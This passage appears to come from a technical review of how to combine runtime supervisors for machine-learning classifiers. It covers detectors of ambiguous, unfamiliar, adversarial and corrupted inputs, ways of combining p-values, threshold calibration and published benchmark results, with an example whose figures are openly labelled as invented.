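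No published study seems to have tested the same supervisors on adversarial, corrupted, invalid and ambiguous inputs together for large photographs, text or steering. Some studies cover two of these input types, such as the ImageNet benchmark, which includes corrupted photographs and human disagreement. The biggest gap is that, outside small images, there is little evidence on whether a supervisor that detects adversarial inputs would also detect ambiguous ones.

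## How can supervisors be combined, and what should follow an alarm?

On small images, softmax entropy detects ambiguous inputs well and MDSA detects most other problem inputs, so an engineer can run both. Together, the two scores can also help the engineer guess the cause of an alarm, if the system checks them in the right order.

### Checking familiarity first

The two-stage rule from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty treats high softmax entropy as a sign of ambiguity only if the input has passed a familiarity check. That check could use feature density or MDSA.

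The order of the checks affects only how the system handles inputs that exceed both thresholds, not which inputs cause an alarm. Checking familiarity first keeps the system from reporting that a picture of a shoe has an even chance of being a 1 or a 4.

Mukhoti and colleagues note that entropy is a good measure of ambiguity when we already know that epistemic uncertainty is low. Passing the familiarity check is evidence that it is low, so high entropy then probably means ambiguity. They also argue from the definition of P(c | x), which is the probability of seeing input *x* with class *c* divided by the probability of seeing *x* at all. If *x* never occurs in the task, the denominator is zero, so the ambiguity of *x* is undefined.

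Engineers who use existing software should check that it applies both softmax entropy and feature density. In the package by Hofman and colleagues, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty has no total score, so selective prediction uses only softmax entropy by default. It would then accept an image of a shoe that the classifier confidently labels as a 1, no matter how low the image's feature density is.

### An invented example

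Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 9,600 are nominal and 100 each are ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid. An entropy score and an unfamiliarity score each raise false alarms for 5% of nominal inputs. The entropy score catches 85 of the ambiguous inputs and 30 of each other kind, while the unfamiliarity score catches 5 and 70. All these numbers are invented. If the two supervisors' alarms are independent within each kind of input, the totals are:

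| Alarm when | Ambiguous caught (of 100) | Others caught (of 300) | All caught (of 400) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy is high | 85 | 90 | 175 | 480 |
| Unfamiliarity is high | 5 | 210 | 215 | 480 |
| Either is high | 86 | 237 | 323 | 936 |
| Both are high | 4 | 63 | 67 | 24 |

For example, both supervisors miss an invalid input with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so together they catch 79 of 100.

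Real supervisors' alarms are rarely independent. Combining two supervisors so that either can trigger an alarm could catch from 295 to 390 problem inputs and raise from 480 to 960 false alarms, depending on how much their alarms overlap.

The table also makes the pair look better than it is, because it allows them almost twice as many false alarms as either supervisor alone. To keep the total at 480, each supervisor would need a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%, and would catch fewer problem inputs.

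The two-stage rule sorts the same 10,000 inputs into three groups:

| Input | Treated as unfamiliar | Treated as ambiguous | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 5 | 81 | 14 |
| Adversarial, corrupted or invalid | 210 | 27 | 63 |
| Nominal | 480 | 456 | 8,664 |

Only 81 of the 564 inputs treated as ambiguous really are ambiguous. How much this matters depends on what the system does with them.

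### Matching the response to the cause

The system should withhold its prediction for an unfamiliar input and send the input to an expert. The two scores can't distinguish between adversarial, corrupted and invalid inputs, but an expert often can, so the expert's form needs an option for "none of these classes". If a simple check can recognise some invalid inputs, such as a file that isn't an ultrasound scan, the system can reject those without asking the expert.

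Developers can add the expert's labels to the training data. When Mukhoti and colleagues used low feature density to choose clear digits for labelling, their classifier reached 90% accuracy with 160 labelled digits, compared with 245 when they used softmax entropy.

De Jong and colleagues state that sending an ambiguous image, meaning one with high aleatoric uncertainty, to a person doesn't lead to better outcomes. The system should instead report the probabilities, as with the ambiguous cancer scan, or collect better data, such as another photograph.

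With these responses, some mistakes are much more serious than others. In the example, the expert reviews 695 inputs, 480 of which are nominal. The 456 nominal inputs treated as ambiguous take none of the expert's time, and the user still gets the classifier's probabilities for them. The 27 unfamiliar inputs treated as ambiguous are more dangerous, because the user sees meaningless probabilities. A stricter familiarity check would reduce their number but send more nominal inputs to the expert.

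### Setting thresholds without examples of failures

Developers rarely have examples of every failure a system will meet. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a study of robots, notes that failures may be too diverse to list. It trains its failure scores without failure data and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to calibrate the alarm thresholds on held-out data.

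Developers can score 1,000 nominal inputs that they didn't use for training and set the threshold so that 50 of the scores exceed it. The false-alarm rate on similar inputs will then be about 5%. Setting the threshold this way doesn't measure how many problem inputs the supervisor will catch.

The same held-out inputs can be used to put different scores on a common scale. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) does this by converting each score to a p-value, the probability that a nominal input gets a score at least as extreme. If 20 of the 1,000 held-out inputs score at least as high as a new input, its p-value is about 0.02, whether the score is an entropy or a distance.

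There are several ways to combine p-values:

- Tippett's method raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a limit. For two independent scores, a limit of 0.0253 gives 5% false alarms.
- Bonferroni's method uses a limit of 0.025 for two scores. This keeps false alarms to at most 5% even if the scores are correlated.
- Fisher's method in effect multiplies the p-values. For two independent scores, an alarm when the product is below 0.0087 gives 5% false alarms.

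If an input has p-values of 0.02 and 0.9, Tippett's method raises an alarm, but Fisher's doesn't, because their product, 0.018, is too large. If both p-values are 0.06, only Fisher's method raises an alarm. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, therefore prefers Tippett's method when each detector specialises in a different problem. Tippett's method also suits combining entropy with MDSA, because MDSA tends to rank ambiguous digits as more familiar than nominal ones. If the system multiplied the p-values, MDSA's high values could offset entropy's low ones and prevent an alarm.

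A voting rule has the same drawback. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding outliers in industrial and other data, raises an alarm only if at least two of four indicators do. If the indicators are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 1.4%, compared with 18.5% if one indicator were enough. But the rule misses any problem that only one indicator can detect.

Formulas for combining independent scores are inaccurate when the scores are correlated. The simplest remedy is to compute the combined score on held-out nominal inputs and use the results to set a new threshold. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) took the larger of two calibrated scores and found that the result was no longer calibrated. Recalibrating it on held-out data fixed this. Tippett's method also worked well, although it assumes independence. For language models, *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) instead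 merges p-values from several layers with averaging functions that preserve the false-alarm guarantee.

All of these methods need held-out inputs that resemble those the system will receive. The input monitor in the aircraft-landing study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, rejects an image if any of the four properties it checks is extreme compared with the training images. The paper gives 1% as an example cutoff. If each check rejected 1% of images at each end of the range, the four together would reject at most 8% of images like those in training. The monitor rejected 19% of the nominal test set, which showed different runways and included aircraft positions that the researchers had removed from the training data.

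If developers have labelled nominal inputs, they can also limit the error rate among accepted predictions. *ShiftGuard* (2026) builds on an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a binomial confidence interval to choose a threshold. For example, if a fixed threshold accepts 1,000 validation inputs and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2.9%. The guarantee doesn't cover fog or attacks that are absent from the validation data.

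Developers can compare supervisors before they have examples of real failures. Bhuyan blurred nominal images, added noise to them and measured how much six detectors' scores changed. The ranking exactly matched the detectors' ranking on a standard set of corrupted images. However, that set also includes blur and noise, and Bhuyan warns that the test may not predict performance in bad weather.

### What combined supervisors have achieved

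Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, introduced the BROAD benchmark and an ensemble of existing scores. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the joint distribution of the scores on correctly classified images. The ensemble treats an input as suspicious if its combination of scores is rare, even if each score alone is ordinary. They selected the scores without unusual images, by leaving out those that were highly correlated with others on ordinary images.

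The table gives AUC-ROCs for an ImageNet classifier called ViT. The Mahalanobis distance was the best single score on average.

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Computer-generated | Corrupted | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
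| Ensemble of five fast scores | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The ensemble is more consistent across image types, although a single score often beats it on one type. The gain was smaller for a second classifier, ResNet-50, where the best ensemble averaged 0.739 and the best single score 0.719. The paper reports a gain of 4.04 percentage points for this classifier, but that is relative to a weaker score in the same table. On images with several labels, that ensemble scored 0.61, lower than maximum softmax at 0.68.

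Bhuyan combined density scores from three pretrained encoders using Tippett's method. The familiar images were from CIFAR-10:

| Score | House numbers | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

Each encoder has a weakness that the combination largely removes. The paper proves that the combination catches at least as many unusual inputs as any one of its detectors at the same p-value limit. But each added detector adds false alarms, so the limit has to be stricter to keep the total the same. The combination can therefore do worse than a single detector. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it scored 0.806 on house numbers, while CLIP alone scored 0.903. The tests included no ambiguous images.

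Results were less encouraging in the aircraft-landing study. Its third monitor uses onboard sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal landing. On the nominal test set, the network was wrong on 20.2% of images. With all three monitors in series, the system accepted wrong outputs on 10.5% of images but rejected correct outputs on 31.1%.

Together, the monitors rejected about 41% of the images, and the error rate among accepted images fell from 20.2% to 17.7%. This was only slightly better than chance, since rejecting as many images at random would have reduced accepted errors to 12.0% of all images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* concludes that current monitors make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. It still recommends filtering out unusual images first, because heavy corruption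 can disable the failure monitor.

Combining different kinds of supervisor seems to help more than combining similar ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which look for unsafe behaviour in language models. Adding two unfamiliarity scores, one of them a Mahalanobis distance, raised the share of failures caught by 7 percentage points on average. An ensemble of guard models did poorly because its members' outputs were highly correlated.

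SIRC, a well-known combination for classifiers, pairs a softmax score with a second score based on features (*Know When to Abstain*, 2025). *VOLTA* (2026) reports that SIRC consistently matched or beat maximum softmax across various out-of-distribution datasets. Li and colleagues object that its evaluation treated familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, whereas a deployed system receives a mixture of both.

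The time needed to run combined supervisors varies widely. The five fast scores in Guille-Escuret and colleagues' smaller ensemble add 19% to 25% to the time for a prediction, while the full ensemble can take up to 13.9 times as long as a prediction. Softmax entropy and MDSA can use the same prediction, so adding entropy to MDSA takes almost no extra time. There is little reason to replace MDSA with DSA, which took almost 18 times as long in Weiss and Tonella's timing test and improved the AUC-ROC on corrupted images by at most 0.02 in Weiss and colleagues' comparison.

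### Can one score cover several causes?

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, argues against running a series of separate detectors. Some of them cost more than the classifier itself, and they may not work well together. The paper proposes a single score for misclassified, adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs, based on four distances in the classifier's feature space:

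- *h* is the distance to the nearest class's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of the class's training images.
- *g* is the distance to the nearest training image.
- *b* is the distance to the nearest decision boundary.
- *c* is the difference between the distances to the two nearest hulls.

The score is

[(h + ε)(g + ε) / (b · c)]^α

where ε is a small positive number and α adjusts the scale. The score rises when an input is far from the training data or close to a boundary between classes. ("Ambiguity" in the paper's title covers both situations, so it is much broader than true ambiguity.)

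Suppose α is 1 and ε is small enough to ignore. A clear, familiar image with *h* = *g* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 4 scores 0.06. If the image is close to a boundary, with *b* = *c* = 0.5, the score rises to 4. An unfamiliar image with *h* = *g* = 8 and *b* = *c* = 4 also scores 4, so one threshold catches both images.

But the two parts can also cancel out. If the unfamiliar image is far from every boundary, with *b* = *c* = 32, it scores 0.06, the same as the clear, familiar image. This could easily happen, since the paper proves that classifiers are confident about any input far enough from their decision boundaries.

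No detection results support the proposal so far. According to the introduction, experiments show that the score catches a considerable portion of errors and unusual inputs, but the results section of the December 2023 version reads "To be added." The paper does report that, for a large ImageNet classifier, the hull calculation takes about 100 milliseconds on a graphics processor and the boundary calculation about 50.

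Researchers have tested other single scores that could respond to both kinds of problem. DSA, for instance, was meant to reflect both how unfamiliar an input is and how close it is to another class, but Weiss and colleagues found that it did no better than chance at detecting ambiguous images.

Another example is DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which gives each class a central point in feature space and measures how close an input is to the nearest of these points. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that an ambiguous image lies between two of them and so looks far from both, as an unfamiliar image does. On CIFAR-10, DUQ detected house numbers with an AUC-ROC of 0.937, slightly below softmax entropy's 0.944.

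A single score covering every cause would need only one threshold, but the system couldn't use it to decide whether to consult an expert or report probabilities. Yousefzadeh's method addresses this by also reporting how unusual each of the four distances is, but the system would then be using several scores again to choose its response.
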